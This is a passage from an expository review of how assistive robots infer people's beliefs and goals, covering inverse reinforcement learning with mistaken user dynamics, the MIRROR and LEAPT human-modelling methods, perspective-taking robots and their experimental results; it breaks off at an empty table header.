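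Sometimes a person needs the robot to explain something more than to fetch a mug. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) addresses cases where a user and a robot disagree about the state of the world, and argues that a good explanation has to fit the user's own understanding of the situation.

### Mistaken ideas about how the machine moves

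People can also be wrong about what their commands do. Someone new to a robot arm may expect a short push to move the gripper 5 cm when it moves it 10 cm, and so keep overshooting the mug. An IRL method that assumes they understand the arm has to treat the overshoot as a slip, or as a wish to go past the mug.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a way to infer such mistakes. Their model of the user is a Boltzmann rule with the following action values:

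Q(s, a) = E_{s′ ~ T}[R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

T is the user's idea of which state s′ will follow when they take action a, and E averages over the outcomes they expect. V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Plain IRL sets T to the machine's real behaviour and searches for the reward R. Reddy and colleagues instead give people tasks with a known reward and search for the T that would make their actions sensible.

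A single task isn't enough for this. If the person always steers to the same mug, the algorithm can explain all their actions by assuming they think every push leads to that mug. The researchers therefore use several tasks with different goals. They can also restrict T to outcomes that some real command could produce, which improves the estimate when the person's idea of the machine is nearly correct.

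Once the robot has an estimate of T, it works out where the user expects a command to take them and chooses the command that will take them there. In the example above, it would move the gripper 5 cm, without needing to know which mug the person wants.

Reddy and colleagues tried this with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites served as a training task. People crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The algorithm inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did.

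With assistance, players succeeded in landing significantly more often and crashed less. The craft moved 30% more slowly on average, and players made 84 actions per minute instead of 18, which helped them keep it steady. On a seven-point scale, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

The researchers take this as evidence that the inferred T was accurate, since they could not directly check what players believed. But a slower spacecraft is probably easier for anyone to land, whatever they believe about gravity. A comparison with a version that simply slowed the craft for everyone would have been more convincing. The method also assumes that the user's idea of the machine stays the same, which is less plausible for someone in their first week with a robot arm.

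### Why the same actions fit several explanations

Adding beliefs to the model creates a new problem, because a stronger desire can make up for a weaker belief. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum illustrate this with Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed a book so badly that he went anyway.

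The same trade-off applies to the mugs. Suppose someone has time for only one reach, and they reach behind the cereal box instead of taking the red mug, which is worth 6 to them. If a blue mug is worth v to them and they believe one is there with probability p, the reach makes sense whenever p × v is greater than 6. The reach therefore fits someone who values a blue mug at 10 and is more than 60% sure it is there just as well as someone who values it at 60 and is more than 10% sure.

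Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how far the unknowns can outnumber the data. In a task with ten states and four actions, a complete record of someone's policy supplies 30 independent numbers. There are 431 unknowns, covering the person's rewards, their beliefs about what each action leads to, and how much they discount the future. Watching the person for longer makes the 30 numbers more precise but doesn't supply any more of them.

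Economists often infer what people want by assuming that their beliefs are correct, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. The alternative is to fix the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that did this by assuming that a server wants only to win the game. Reddy and colleagues also fix the reward, by giving people known tasks.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate both at once. They search for the reward and the internal dynamics (the person's idea of how the world responds to their actions) that together maximise

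average of [log P(a | s, R, T) + λ · log T(s′ | s, a)]

The first part measures how well R and T explain the person's actions. The second measures how well T predicts what happened next, and λ sets how much this counts. Suppose someone keeps steering the gripper through a narrow gap between the box and a glass of water. They may care a lot about saving time, or think the gripper is narrower than it is. With λ at zero, the method has little basis for choosing between the two. A high λ favours the first explanation, because it amounts to assuming the person understands the gripper well.

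The designer chooses λ, so the inferred beliefs and desires depend partly on an assumption and not only on the person's behaviour. Wei and colleagues wanted a policy that performed well, and they found in tests on simulated robots that a high λ made the learned policy more robust. A designer can't learn from that result how well a particular user understands their arm.

A simulation by Reddy and colleagues suggests that separate training tasks are worth the extra effort. They created users with mistaken ideas about how to move around a grid, and standard IRL failed to recover what these users wanted. A method that estimated rewards and dynamics together did better than chance, but much worse than IRL that first learned the users' mistakes from tasks with known goals.

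### Observations that separate belief from desire

Searching is especially informative. In the food-truck experiment, when the student went straight to the nearest truck, neither the participants nor the model could infer much about the other two. When the student checked the hidden spot first, both could infer how the student ranked all three trucks and what the student had expected to find. Likewise, if someone looks behind the cereal box, sees the blue mug and then goes back to the red one, the robot can be fairly confident that they prefer red.

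Gaze can help even if the person doesn't search. If the robot knows that the person has seen the blue mug, one push towards red raises the probability of red from 0.30 to 0.76, as in plain IRL. If it knows that they haven't, the probability stays at 0.30, because they would have pushed towards red whichever colour they prefer. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, participants steered the robot through a screen, and an eye tracker on the monitor recorded where they looked. Gaze is harder to measure across a room. Kolb and colleagues use the direction of the hips and shoulders because head direction is unreliable at that distance, but this would reveal little about where a wheelchair user is looking if they turn only their head. People can also look straight at a mug without noticing it.

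Facial expressions are another source of evidence. Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, showed people someone's reaction to an outcome and asked them to infer what that person had wanted and expected. Participants could work out the person's desires in every condition. A robot could learn more from a delighted look when the blue mug comes into view than from several pushes of the joystick.

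The robot can also observe the person in a second situation. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that observing an agent with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can reveal that reward, up to a constant. The result applies to agents who know how each environment works, so the new situation should be one the person understands correctly.

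In the kitchen, the robot could create that situation by moving the cereal box. After the first push, it gives red a probability of 0.34. If the person can then see both mugs, a push towards blue raises the probability of blue to 0.93, while another push towards red raises the probability of red to 0.79. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) develops a general method for choosing such moves. The robot steers towards states where the person's next action will best distinguish between their possible goals. The method covers goals but not beliefs, and the experiments used tasks with discrete states and predictable results. Moving the box would also change what the person believes, so the robot might never find out whether they had known about the blue mug, but it would no longer need to know this to hand over the right mug.

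## Building the model of the person out of the robot's own model

Most methods for inferring beliefs need a designer to describe how people see, update their beliefs and plan. Baker and colleagues could write such a description by hand for a student walking between food trucks, but writing one for camera images of a cluttered table or laser scans of a busy road is much harder. MIRROR, which Chen and colleagues presented in 2022, instead starts with a copy of the robot's own model and adjusts small parts of it to fit a few recordings of the person.

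Harold Soh, one of the three researchers, explains the reasoning in *Creating robots that are clever communicators*, an article from AI Singapore, which funded the work. Building a human model by hand requires spelling out every assumption, which works well only for narrow tasks. A model fitted to data alone needs a lot of it, and good data about people is hard to get. Soh combined the two approaches by starting from what the robot already knows. *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) classes MIRROR as a hybrid of the two.

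With MIRROR, the person keeps control of the machine, and the robot helps by choosing what to show or tell them. In the kitchen, it could outline the blue mug on a screen or mention it aloud, but it would not steer the arm.

### Learning the task first

The robot first practises the task in a simulator, using reinforcement learning. An expert policy chooses many of the actions early in training and a smaller share as training continues. This training produces the self-model, which consists of a world model and a policy.

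The world model compresses each situation into a *latent state*, a list of numbers that captures what matters for the task. Chen and colleagues used 48 numbers for a simple driving game and 128 for a realistic driving simulator. The neural networks learn a useful encoding during training, so nobody decides in advance what each number stands for. The table lists the networks in the self-model.

| Network | What it takes in | What it produces |
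|---|---|---|
| Transition network | Latent state and action | The next latent state |
| Decoders, one for each sense | Latent state | What the sensors would detect |
| Reward network | Latent state | The reward |
| Inference network | Previous latent state, last action, new observations | An estimate of the current latent state |
| Policy | Latent state | The action to take |

If the arm moves 10 cm to the left, the transition network predicts the new situation and a decoder predicts the new camera image. When the real image arrives, the inference network uses it to correct the estimate of the situation. This estimate is a probability distribution over latent states, so it serves as the robot's belief.

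To train the world model, Chen and colleagues maximise the following sum over all the steps of the robot's practice:

log p(x_t | z_t) + log p(r_t | z_t) − KL[q(z_t) ‖ p(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})]

Here z_t is the latent state, x_t is what the sensors detected and r_t is the reward. The first two terms are high when the latent state contains enough information to reconstruct the observations and the reward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the probability distribution q, the robot's estimate after looking, is from p, its forecast before looking. Training keeps this divergence small so that the robot can later predict several steps ahead without new observations.

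While the robot practiced, Chen and colleagues randomly removed some of its sensor readings, such as some of the laser distances in the driving simulator. This significantly improved the human models they later built from the self-model. Their explanation is that a person's view is often an incomplete version of the robot's, so the self-model needs experience with incomplete views.

### Adding the implants

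The human model starts as an exact copy of the self-model. Chen and colleagues then insert *implants*, which are small adjustable functions, and leave the rest of the copy fixed.

A *perceptual implant* changes the observations before they reach the inference network. In the simple driving game, it consists of four distances, which set how far the driver can see ahead and behind in each of two lanes. The copy receives no information about cars beyond those distances. In a bomb-defusing game, the implant consists of six probabilities, one for each terminal, that the player notices it within a second.

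A *policy implant* is a small neural network that changes what the copy does with its beliefs by adding a correction to the policy's output. If the robot would steer 2 degrees left where the driver usually steers 5, the implant adds 3. The correction depends on the latent state, so the model can represent someone who is cautious near other cars and bold on an empty road.

Designers can also build in what they already know about a user. If someone has a narrow field of vision, the implant could start with that shape, so the robot would only have to learn the width. Chen and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, an implant for people who are slow to change their minds. It would mix the old belief with the new one in an adjustable proportion.

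To fit the implants, the robot watches the person do the task and searches for the settings that minimise this loss:

L(χ) = − Σ_t E[log π(a_t | z_t)] − λ · log p(χ)

χ is the set of adjustable numbers in the implants, and a_t is what the person did at time t. The latent state z_t is now an estimate of what the person believed at time t. The robot computes this estimate by passing its own observations through the perceptual implant and then through the inference network. Because it can't be certain of the person's belief, it draws samples from the estimate and averages over them. E denotes this average.

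The policy π, including any policy implant, gives the probability of the person's action under that belief. The loss includes the negative logarithm of this probability, which is close to zero when the probability is high and large when it is low. The optional last term uses p(χ), the designer's view of which settings are plausible, and λ sets how much weight that view gets relative to the data.

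IRL would fit the same actions by varying the reward function, which does not appear in this loss. MIRROR varies its model of what the person sees and how they act, but the copied policy is still based on the reward that the robot trained on.

### Explaining a push towards the red mug

Suppose the robot learned the kitchen task with a reward of 10 for fetching a blue mug and 6 for a red one, because most people in the household like blue. When the robot can see both mugs, its policy pushes towards blue with probability 0.88 and towards red with probability 0.12. When it can see only the red mug, the probability of pushing towards red rises to 0.88.

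The person now pushes towards the red mug. Without any implants, this push is surprising under the copy, because the person's view in the copy covers the whole table. A perceptual implant that sets a viewing distance for each direction can remove the surprise. If the person's view towards the cereal box ends before the blue mug, the red mug is the only target left in the copy.

The designer might assign a prior probability of 0.1 to this setting and 0.9 to the one in which the person can see both mugs. With λ = 1, the losses are as follows.

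| Pushes towards red | Loss if the person sees both mugs | Loss if the blue mug is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.23 | 2.43 |
| 2 | 4.36 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 10.74 | 2.94 |

After one push, the robot still assumes that the person can see both mugs, since the push may have been a slip. A second push makes it more likely that the person can't see the mug behind the box. The robot then applies the same setting to anything else behind the box, so it would also expect the person not to see a sugar bowl there.

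MIRROR keeps only the best setting it finds. After two pushes, a Bayesian method using the same numbers would still give a probability of 0.14 that the person can see the blue mug. MIRROR would treat the mug as hidden and not record the uncertainty. A policy implant that favoured red could also explain the pushes, and the pushes alone don't show which implant is right.

Before it has any evidence, the robot assumes that the person is like itself, as Gordon's observers do. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) proposes this assumption as a general starting point for machines.

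### Simulating the person and the world together

Once the implants fit, the robot uses both models to predict what would happen if it gave the person a particular piece of information. It keeps two latent states. One represents what the robot believes about the table, and the other represents what it thinks the person believes. Each step of the simulation has seven parts:

1. The human model picks an action based on the person's belief. The person knows only about the red mug, so they push towards it.
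2. The robot's transition network works out what that action does to the world. The arm moves towards the red mug.
3. The decoders generate what the robot's sensors would detect next, which is a table with two mugs and a box.
4. The perceptual implant removes what the person can't see, so the blue mug disappears.
5. A communication filter selects something from the robot's generated observations to pass on, such as the part of the image that shows the blue mug.
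6. The robot overlays this on the person's view. The person now sees the red mug, the box and an outlined blue mug.
7. The inference network updates the person's belief, which now includes the blue mug.

When the simulation returns to the first part, the human model will probably push towards blue. The robot can repeat the cycle to look any number of steps ahead.

The simulation always predicts the person's actions from the person's belief, and the consequences of those actions from the robot's belief. It can therefore predict that a driver will change lanes into a car they haven't noticed. It needs no special rule for how messages affect people, because a message is another observation, and the inference network has already learned from practice how observations change beliefs. This assumes that the person would draw the same conclusion from a message as the robot would.

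### Choosing what to say

The robot chooses the communication filters that maximise

J = E[Σ_t γ^t · (r(z_t) − C(ω_t))]

Here ω_t is the setting of the filter at time t, which determines what the robot passes on. C(ω_t) is the cost of communicating it, r is the task reward, and γ again discounts later steps. The expectation E averages over the simulated futures. Chen and colleagues search for good settings with the cross-entropy method, which tries many random settings, keeps the best, and samples new settings near them. The robot carries out the first step of the plan, then replans with its new observations.

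In the experiments with simulated people, the cost grew with the square of the number of items communicated. Suppose that in the kitchen, outlining n objects costs 0.5 × n², and that the person will take a blue mug if they know about one. Leaving out γ, the options compare like this:

| What the robot outlines | What the person takes | Reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Red mug | 6 |
| Red mug | Red mug | 5.5 |
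| Blue mug | Blue mug | 9.5 |
| Both mugs | Blue mug | 8 |

The robot outlines only the blue mug. If the implant indicated that the person could already see it, saying nothing would score 10 and the robot would stay silent.

Whether a message is worth sending depends on the penalties the designer chooses. In the simple driving game, the penalty was 5 for a crash and 0.03 for one spoken message, so a message was worthwhile if it cut the chance of a crash by more than 0.6 percentage points. The penalty for five messages at once was 0.75, so they had to cut the chance of a crash by more than 15 points.

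Another approach is to make the person's beliefs as accurate as possible without determining which beliefs matter. The assistant in *Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) does this by picking the observation that minimises the KL divergence between its own belief and the belief it expects the person to form. It doesn't need to know the task while it is helping. To learn how the person forms beliefs, it asks them after each attempt what they were trying to do, then infers what beliefs would explain their actions.

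Twelve people tried the assistant on four tasks, and it substantially improved their performance. In the Lunar Lander game, it learned to exaggerate the spacecraft's tilt on the display, possibly because players tend to underestimate the tilt. MIRROR selects its messages from what the robot itself expects to observe, so it can leave things out but cannot exaggerate them.

Belief matching is attractive for an assistive robot because the robot doesn't have to guess what the user wants. But a person can be wrong about many things that don't matter to them. If someone has moved a spoon behind the toaster, a robot that matches beliefs has a reason to mention it even to a user who only wants a drink.

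### Tests with simulated people

Chen and colleagues first tested MIRROR with simulated people in three games. They recorded 10 volunteers playing each game for 24 to 36 rounds per setting and built a simulated player from each volunteer's data. Because they knew how the simulated players worked, they could compare the learned human models with them.

| Game | What the player is missing | What the robot can reveal |
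|---|---|---|
| Driving in fog | Cars behind, and cars more than two units ahead | Positions and speeds of other cars |
| Search and rescue in smoke | Everything more than 1.5 units away | Parts of the map, and where the victim and obstacles are |
| Bomb defusal | The type of bomb, and which of six terminals matters | Pictures of terminals, and the type of bomb |

In the bomb game, the robot had trained with outdated rules, so it sometimes recommended the wrong button. The player knew the current rules but was slow to find the right terminal. The robot's messages explained its recommendations so that the player could check them.

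The main rivals were two methods that learn to imitate the player. *Behavioural cloning* fits a policy directly to the recorded actions. Its main weakness, as Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) explain in *SQIL*, is that a small mistake takes the imitator into a situation the recordings don't cover, where it is likely to make more mistakes. Their method, soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), lets the imitator practise in the environment. It gets a reward of 1 for doing what the person did in a recorded situation and 0 for everything else, so it learns to return to situations the recordings cover.

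Chen and colleagues gave cloning and SQIL two advantages over MIRROR. Both methods received exact information about what the player could see, while MIRROR received the robot's full view and had to learn the limits of the player's view. In the fog and smoke settings, cloning and SQIL trained on twice as many recordings as MIRROR, because they also needed clear-weather data to perform reasonably.

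Cloning predicted the players' actions best, scoring higher than MIRROR on recordings that neither had trained on, both in clear conditions and in fog or smoke. But MIRROR's models were far more useful for deciding what to tell the player.

The likely reason is that a robot planning a message has to predict what the person will do after receiving it. The recordings showed people who could see everything and people who could see very little, but probably few or none who were in thick fog and had just heard about one particular car. A cloned policy has to extrapolate from those recordings to predict how such a message would change someone's actions, while MIRROR can work it out from its world model. A designer who chose a human model by how well it predicts ordinary behaviour would have picked the wrong one.

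In the driving and bomb games, players did best with MIRROR's help. MIRROR communicated about as much as an ideal assistant that used the simulated player's own program as its human model. MIRROR's models were already good after training on four recorded rounds, a fifth of the data.

In the rescue game, players helped by SQIL finished one or two steps sooner than those helped by MIRROR. SQIL achieved this by revealing almost the whole map, mostly through speech and in no discernible pattern, and it spoke no less when given more training data. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1, while two spoken messages at once carried a penalty of 0.4, so the steps saved did not make up for even one such pair of messages. A firefighter who didn't mind the extra messages might still prefer the faster help.

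The learned implants also made sense. In fog and smoke, they represented players as seeing only a small area around themselves. In the bomb game, the average chance of noticing a given terminal was about 0.05 per second. At that rate, finding the right one takes 20 seconds on average, but players had 15 seconds to get through three stages.

These simulated people were easier to model than real ones. They took in everything the robot told them and never forgot it. The driver planned ahead to maximise a reward, and the firefighter took the shortest path between goals that Chen and colleagues had specified by hand. A robot trained by reinforcement learning behaves in much the same way, so the tests suited a method that assumes people resemble the robot.

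### Driving in fog

The second experiment put real people in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. Chen and colleagues recruited 21 people from their university community, with an average age of 23, to drive along a two-lane highway in dense fog using a steering wheel and pedals. Other cars sped up and slowed down and did not avoid the participant's car. The assistant had a laser scanner that worked in fog, and could draw boxes around cars on the display or speak sentences generated by a small language model, such as a warning about a car coming up from behind.

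Each participant drove six rounds under each of four conditions. The first six rounds had no assistance and supplied the training data for that person's human model. The remaining rounds compared three assistants, in an order that varied between participants. These were MIRROR, behavioural cloning, and MIRROR-KL, which had the same implants as MIRROR but chose its messages by belief matching. The study left out SQIL because its training took several hours.

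Six rounds were enough for the perceptual implants to match the conditions well. They represented drivers who could see cars beside them but not far ahead or behind.

Participants had significantly fewer collisions with MIRROR than with the cloning assistant. They also found MIRROR's messages more helpful and better timed, trusted it more, and reported less mental effort. One participant said that the cloning assistant "doesn't inform me about the cars that are approaching from the rear". Chen and colleagues found that the cloned models quickly overfitted, matching the training rounds too closely to predict anything else.

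MIRROR-KL communicated more than five times as much as MIRROR, both on the display and in speech, without making driving significantly safer. It repeatedly told drivers that no car was behind them, which was accurate and brought their beliefs closer to the robot's, but gave them nothing to act on. Since the two assistants differed only in how they chose messages, the comparison is good evidence that weighing information by its effect on the task reduces unnecessary messages.

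When asked which assistant they were most comfortable with, 14 of the 21 participants chose MIRROR and seven chose MIRROR-KL. For a drive of an hour or more, 18 chose MIRROR. Nobody chose the cloning assistant. Some people liked the constant updates, including one who felt "annoyed and safe at the same time", and a few found MIRROR so quiet that they weren't sure it was working. MIRROR couldn't learn how much reassurance each person wanted because it used the same penalty for communicating with everyone.

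Participants had fewer collisions with MIRROR than without help, but this comparison is weaker because the unassisted rounds always came first, and practice may explain part of the improvement. A large practice effect is less likely, though, because participants had already driven three rounds in the fog before the experiment began.

It is also unclear how much of MIRROR's advantage over cloning came from social projection. MIRROR's self-model was trained extensively in the simulator, while the cloned model learned only from recordings. SQIL would have been a fairer comparison because it also trains in the environment. MIRROR did beat SQIL in two of the three simpler games, so training in the environment probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

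### The missing comparison with IRL

None of the comparison methods in these experiments was designed to infer what the person wanted. Behavioural cloning has no reward function. SQIL uses rewards of 1 and 0 to train an imitator, but these only mark which actions came from the recordings.

Chen and colleagues came closest to testing an IRL method in a preliminary trial of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Reddy and colleagues describe as a way of implementing IRL. GAIL trains one neural network to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the person's, and uses that network's output as the imitator's reward. SQIL did better in all the preliminary tests, so Chen and colleagues left GAIL out of the main comparison. GAIL copies behaviour, whereas a robot that used IRL as an observer would infer a person's reward function, allow for what the person could see, and plan its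 messages accordingly.

Chen and colleagues also used IRL to build the simulated driver in their experiments. They inferred reward weights from the volunteers' driving with the maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues. The features were the distance to the centre of the road, the distances to the other cars and the driver's own action. The simulated driver then planned its moves to maximise the inferred reward.

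The ideal assistant in the driving game therefore had an IRL model of the driver, with the right reward function and field of view. This suggests that IRL can provide a good enough human model for planning messages, at least when the driver maximises a reward of that form. It doesn't show how many recordings an IRL observer would need to learn the reward and the field of view. In a fair test, an IRL observer would get the same four recorded rounds and opportunity to practise in the environment as MIRROR. As of 2022, Chen and colleagues had shown that their form of social projection could beat imitation, but not that it could beat IRL.

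### A reward that the robot already had

MIRROR did not infer what people wanted either. Chen and colleagues wrote the reward function for each task by hand, trained the robot with it, and used the same function to plan the robot's messages. They mention that the two functions could differ, but leave this to future work. The robot learned what people could see and how they acted, but projected its own reward function onto them.

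The reward function for the highway shows how much a designer has to assume. The reward rose with speed up to the limit of 40 km/h. The penalty was 1 for changing lanes, 2 for having a car within 20 metres ahead or behind, and 4 for having a car within 1.6 metres on any side. Above the speed limit, the penalty equalled the excess speed, so driving at 45 km/h would incur a penalty of 5 if the formula uses km/h. That is more than the penalty for nearly touching another car, which many drivers would consider worse than speeding by 5 km/h.

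In dense fog, this probably made little difference, because everyone wants to avoid a crash, so a warning about a hidden car is useful to almost any driver. People's preferences in a kitchen vary much more. Suppose the person has seen both mugs and likes red better. A robot that values blue at 10 and red at 6 will assume they are pushing toward the red mug because they can't see the blue one well, and it will outline the blue mug for them.

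If the person keeps heading for the red mug, the explanation can no longer be that they haven't seen the blue one, because the robot has just shown it to them. A policy implant can still learn that this person heads for red whatever they see. The robot will then predict the pushes correctly and stop mentioning the blue mug, since the message would incur a penalty without changing what the person does. But it will still count the red mug as second best, because no implant changes the reward it plans with. If the robot also controlled the arm and used the same reward to choose its movements, it would have a reason to steer towards the blue mug.

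This limit applies to MIRROR, not to social projection in general. Four years earlier, *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced agents that infer each other's hidden goals by finding which goal would make their own policy produce the other's actions. In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) let the copy's estimate of each situation's value change along with the rest of the model, with a penalty for moving far from the original. They tested this in a small grid world with an agent trained to collect food, and its copy learned to imitate another agent that was heading for a corner.

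## Inferring beliefs and goals by taking the person's place

In MIRROR's experiments, the perceptual implants only removed things from the robot's view. Such implants can't represent a person who sees something the robot doesn't, such as a mug that the robot's arm hides from its camera. Other projection methods avoid this limit, and the limit of MIRROR's fixed reward function, by working out what the robot would see from the person's position, or what it would have to want in order to act as the person does.

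### Early perspective-taking robots

Trafton, Cassimatis and colleagues (2005), in *Enabling effective human-robot interaction using perspective-taking in robots*, studied how astronauts work together and then built a robot with a simple version of the ability to take another's perspective. *Using Computational Cognitive Models to Improve Human-Robot Interaction* (Schultz, 2007) describes the tapes they used, in which two astronauts and a ground controller trained for an assembly task on the space station. Over about 4,000 utterances, the astronauts changed their frame of reference roughly every other time they spoke. About a quarter of the time, they had to take someone else's perspective or make someone else take theirs.

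An astronaut says "Pass me the wrench". The robot can see two wrenches, but something blocks the astronaut's view of one of them. People in the robot's position tend to pass the wrench they know the astronaut can see, and the robot could also solve such problems. In *Perspective-Taking With Robots* (2005), people who had made an ambiguous request preferred a robot that either asked what they meant or took their perspective and acted on it.

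In *Using perspective taking to learn from ambiguous demonstrations*, Breazeal, Berlin and colleagues (2006) gave a humanoid robot called Leonardo two sets of beliefs, one for itself and one for the person in front of it, both maintained by the same software. For the person's set, the software converted the positions of objects to the person's point of view, then dropped anything outside their field of vision or behind a barrier. If a lit button moved out of the person's sight behind a barrier and its light went out, Leonardo updated its own belief but still represented the person as thinking the button was lit.

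In one demonstration, a person taught Leonardo to turn on all the buttons on a table, but barriers hid two of the four buttons from the person. From Leonardo's side, the lesson seemed to be that some buttons should stay off, but every button the person could see was on. Leonardo compared the two interpretations, pointed to a hidden button and gave the person a questioning look. The person took down the barrier and confirmed that the button was part of the task.

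Breazeal, Gray and Berlin (2009) explain in *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots* how Leonardo later used a person's beliefs to infer their goals. The robot matched the person's movement to one of its own, then looked up what goal it would have when moving that way. If the person reached for the lock on a box, Leonardo inferred that they wanted to unlock the box so they could open it and get the cookies they believed were inside. It then used its own beliefs to plan how to help. If someone else had moved the cookies while the person was away, Leonardo could unlock the box that now held them.

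The same researchers asked 20 people to help a partner in this situation, with cookies in one box and chips in another. The partner left, an experimenter swapped the snacks, and the partner came back and tried to open the box that had held the cookies. Fourteen of the 20 handed over cookies from their own supply and three handed over chips, so the task is not trivial even for people.

Leonardo settled on a single goal and could recognise only goals that it could pursue itself. Its designers also had to describe the objects and the steps of each task by hand.

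### Picturing what the robot cannot see

*Latent Emission-Augmented Perspective-Taking (LEAPT) for Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Lim and colleagues, 2023) replaces these descriptions with neural networks that learn from images. LEAPT comes from the same laboratory as MIRROR and extends MIRROR's self-model to situations where the person can see more than the robot.

Suppose the robot is holding a tray that blocks its view of half the table. It knows that the blue mug is either to the left or to the right of the kettle, but not which. LEAPT would then take four steps:

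1. The robot samples one complete state of the table that fits what its camera shows, for example with the mug on the left.
2. A decoder turns this state into a picture of the whole scene.
3. A rendering network combines the picture with the person's pose, which is their position and the direction they face, and produces the view they would have.
4. A copy of the robot's own inference network takes in this view and produces the belief the robot would form if it saw the same thing.

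The robot repeats these steps with many samples. The person sees the mug on the left in some samples and on the right in others, and always believes it is where they see it. Since the person knows where the mug is in every sample, the robot can conclude that they know its location even though the robot doesn't, and ask them.

As the robot moves around, it records its pose, what it sees and a complete picture of the scene. From these records, the rendering network learns how the view depends on the pose. The robot then replaces its own pose with the person's to render the person's view. Chen and colleagues first tried to render this view directly from the latent state, without the complete picture, but the network ignored the pose because the latent state already contained the robot's own view.

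### Why LEAPT splits the latent state

The complete picture is available only during training, so the robot has to learn to work without it. Designers can prepare a standard world model, which has a single latent state, by randomly withholding the complete picture during training. Chen and colleagues found that this made the model overconfident and its images blurry. If the mug is on the left in half the training runs and on the right in the other half, the image with the smallest average error has a faint mug on each side. That image doesn't match any real table, so it is useless for working out what the person sees.

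LEAPT instead divides the latent state into s, which represents what the robot can observe, and h, which represents what it can't. During training, one network works out h from the complete picture, and another has to predict it without the picture. The training loss includes the divergence between their answers:

KL[q(h_t | y_{1:t}) ‖ p(h_t | s_t, s_{t−1}, h_{t−1}, a_{t−1})]

Here y is the complete picture and a is the robot's action. If the same s occurs with a mug on the left in some runs and on the right in others, the predicting network must give probability to both positions to keep the divergence small. In use, the robot samples h from this network. Each sample should show the mug clearly in one place, and the variation between samples represents the robot's uncertainty.

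### Testing LEAPT

Chen and colleagues compared LEAPT with two models that had an undivided latent state, one of them deterministic. All the models trained on the same 30 to 300 short runs per task, in which the robot acted at random, so training required no recordings of real people. The tests with simulated people covered three tasks.

| Task | What the person can see | What the robot has to infer |
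|---|---|---|
| False belief | Which of two boxes holds a drill, before walking away | Where the person thinks the drill is after the robot has or hasn't swapped the boxes |
| Fetching a tool | One of six objects on a computer screen | Which object the person sees, from messages about its colour or type |
| Assembling a table | A peg and a hole, depending on where the person stands | Whether the person can see the hole, and how far it is from the peg |

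When the robot had swapped the boxes, the comparison models failed to predict that the person would have a false belief. LEAPT predicted the person's beliefs better in most cases. In the tool task, LEAPT's predictions at first included all six objects, narrowed to a brown cabinet and a brown table when the person said "brown", and settled on the table after the next message. The standard model kept producing a single image, which was often blurry. Once the messages had identified the object, though, the comparison models did well, while LEAPT's predictions remained too uncertain.

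The researchers then recruited 12 people, with an average age of 22, to do the tool and table tasks in virtual reality. They did not run the false-belief test with real people. The best version of LEAPT again predicted participants' beliefs significantly better than the comparison models. But the researchers worked out the "true" beliefs from what participants had told the robot. If someone said they saw a table, the reference answer gave every kind of table the same probability, even though that person could see which table it was. The result is good evidence that LEAPT tracks what people's messages imply, but weaker evidence that it can tell what they believe.

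LEAPT also needs the person's pose. A virtual reality headset measures this directly, but a robot in a kitchen would have to estimate it. A small error in the estimated angle of someone's head could make the robot wrong about whether they can see the blue mug. Chen and colleagues suggest that the robot could consider several possible poses, as it already does with states of the world, but they have not tested this.

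People also form beliefs from what others tell them. A carer might have told the person that the blue mug is in the dishwasher. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (Gurney and Marsella, 2026) therefore proposes reconstructing all the information a person has come across, along with its order, sources and credibility. In the paper's example, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Someone who knows only the label will expect chocolate, but someone whose trusted friend has told them to ignore the label will expect popcorn.

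Gurney and Marsella object that simulation limits the observer to beliefs that fit the observer's own perspective. This objection applies only partly to LEAPT, which reconstructs what the person could have seen but assumes that the person would draw the same conclusions from it as the robot. Gurney and Marsella's alternative is a formal theory, with a program to show that its definitions are consistent, so it is not yet known how well the theory would predict a real person's beliefs.

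### Using the robot's own experience as training data

LEAPT infers beliefs but not goals. A network could learn to infer both from examples of behaviour, but someone would have to label each example with what the person wanted and believed, which nobody can observe directly. Bianco and Ognibene (2022), in *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation*, take the labels from the robot. While it does a task, the robot has access to its own target and beliefs, so every run produces a labelled example.

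The experiments used simulated mazes of 11 by 11 squares. An agent had to find a target among three identical decoys, but could see only the 5 by 5 area around it. The agent's planner kept a map of how likely the target was to be in each square. A separate network, the reader, learned to infer the agent's target from up to five past steps. It also learned to predict the agent's next action and position. One version of the reader also had to reproduce the agent's map of beliefs.

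The robot therefore needs its planner only to produce the training data. MIRROR and LEAPT run a copy of the robot's own model whenever they interpret someone, whereas this reader maps behaviour directly to an answer. Bianco and Ognibene expect this to save computing time and to keep the robot's own actions from interfering with how it interprets other people's actions.

The table shows how often each reader picked the right target in mazes it hadn't seen before. Each training maze supplied 30 runs. In the hidden-target cases, the agent could see all three decoys but not the target.

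| Training mazes | All cases, with belief task | All cases, without | Hidden target, with belief task | Hidden target, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
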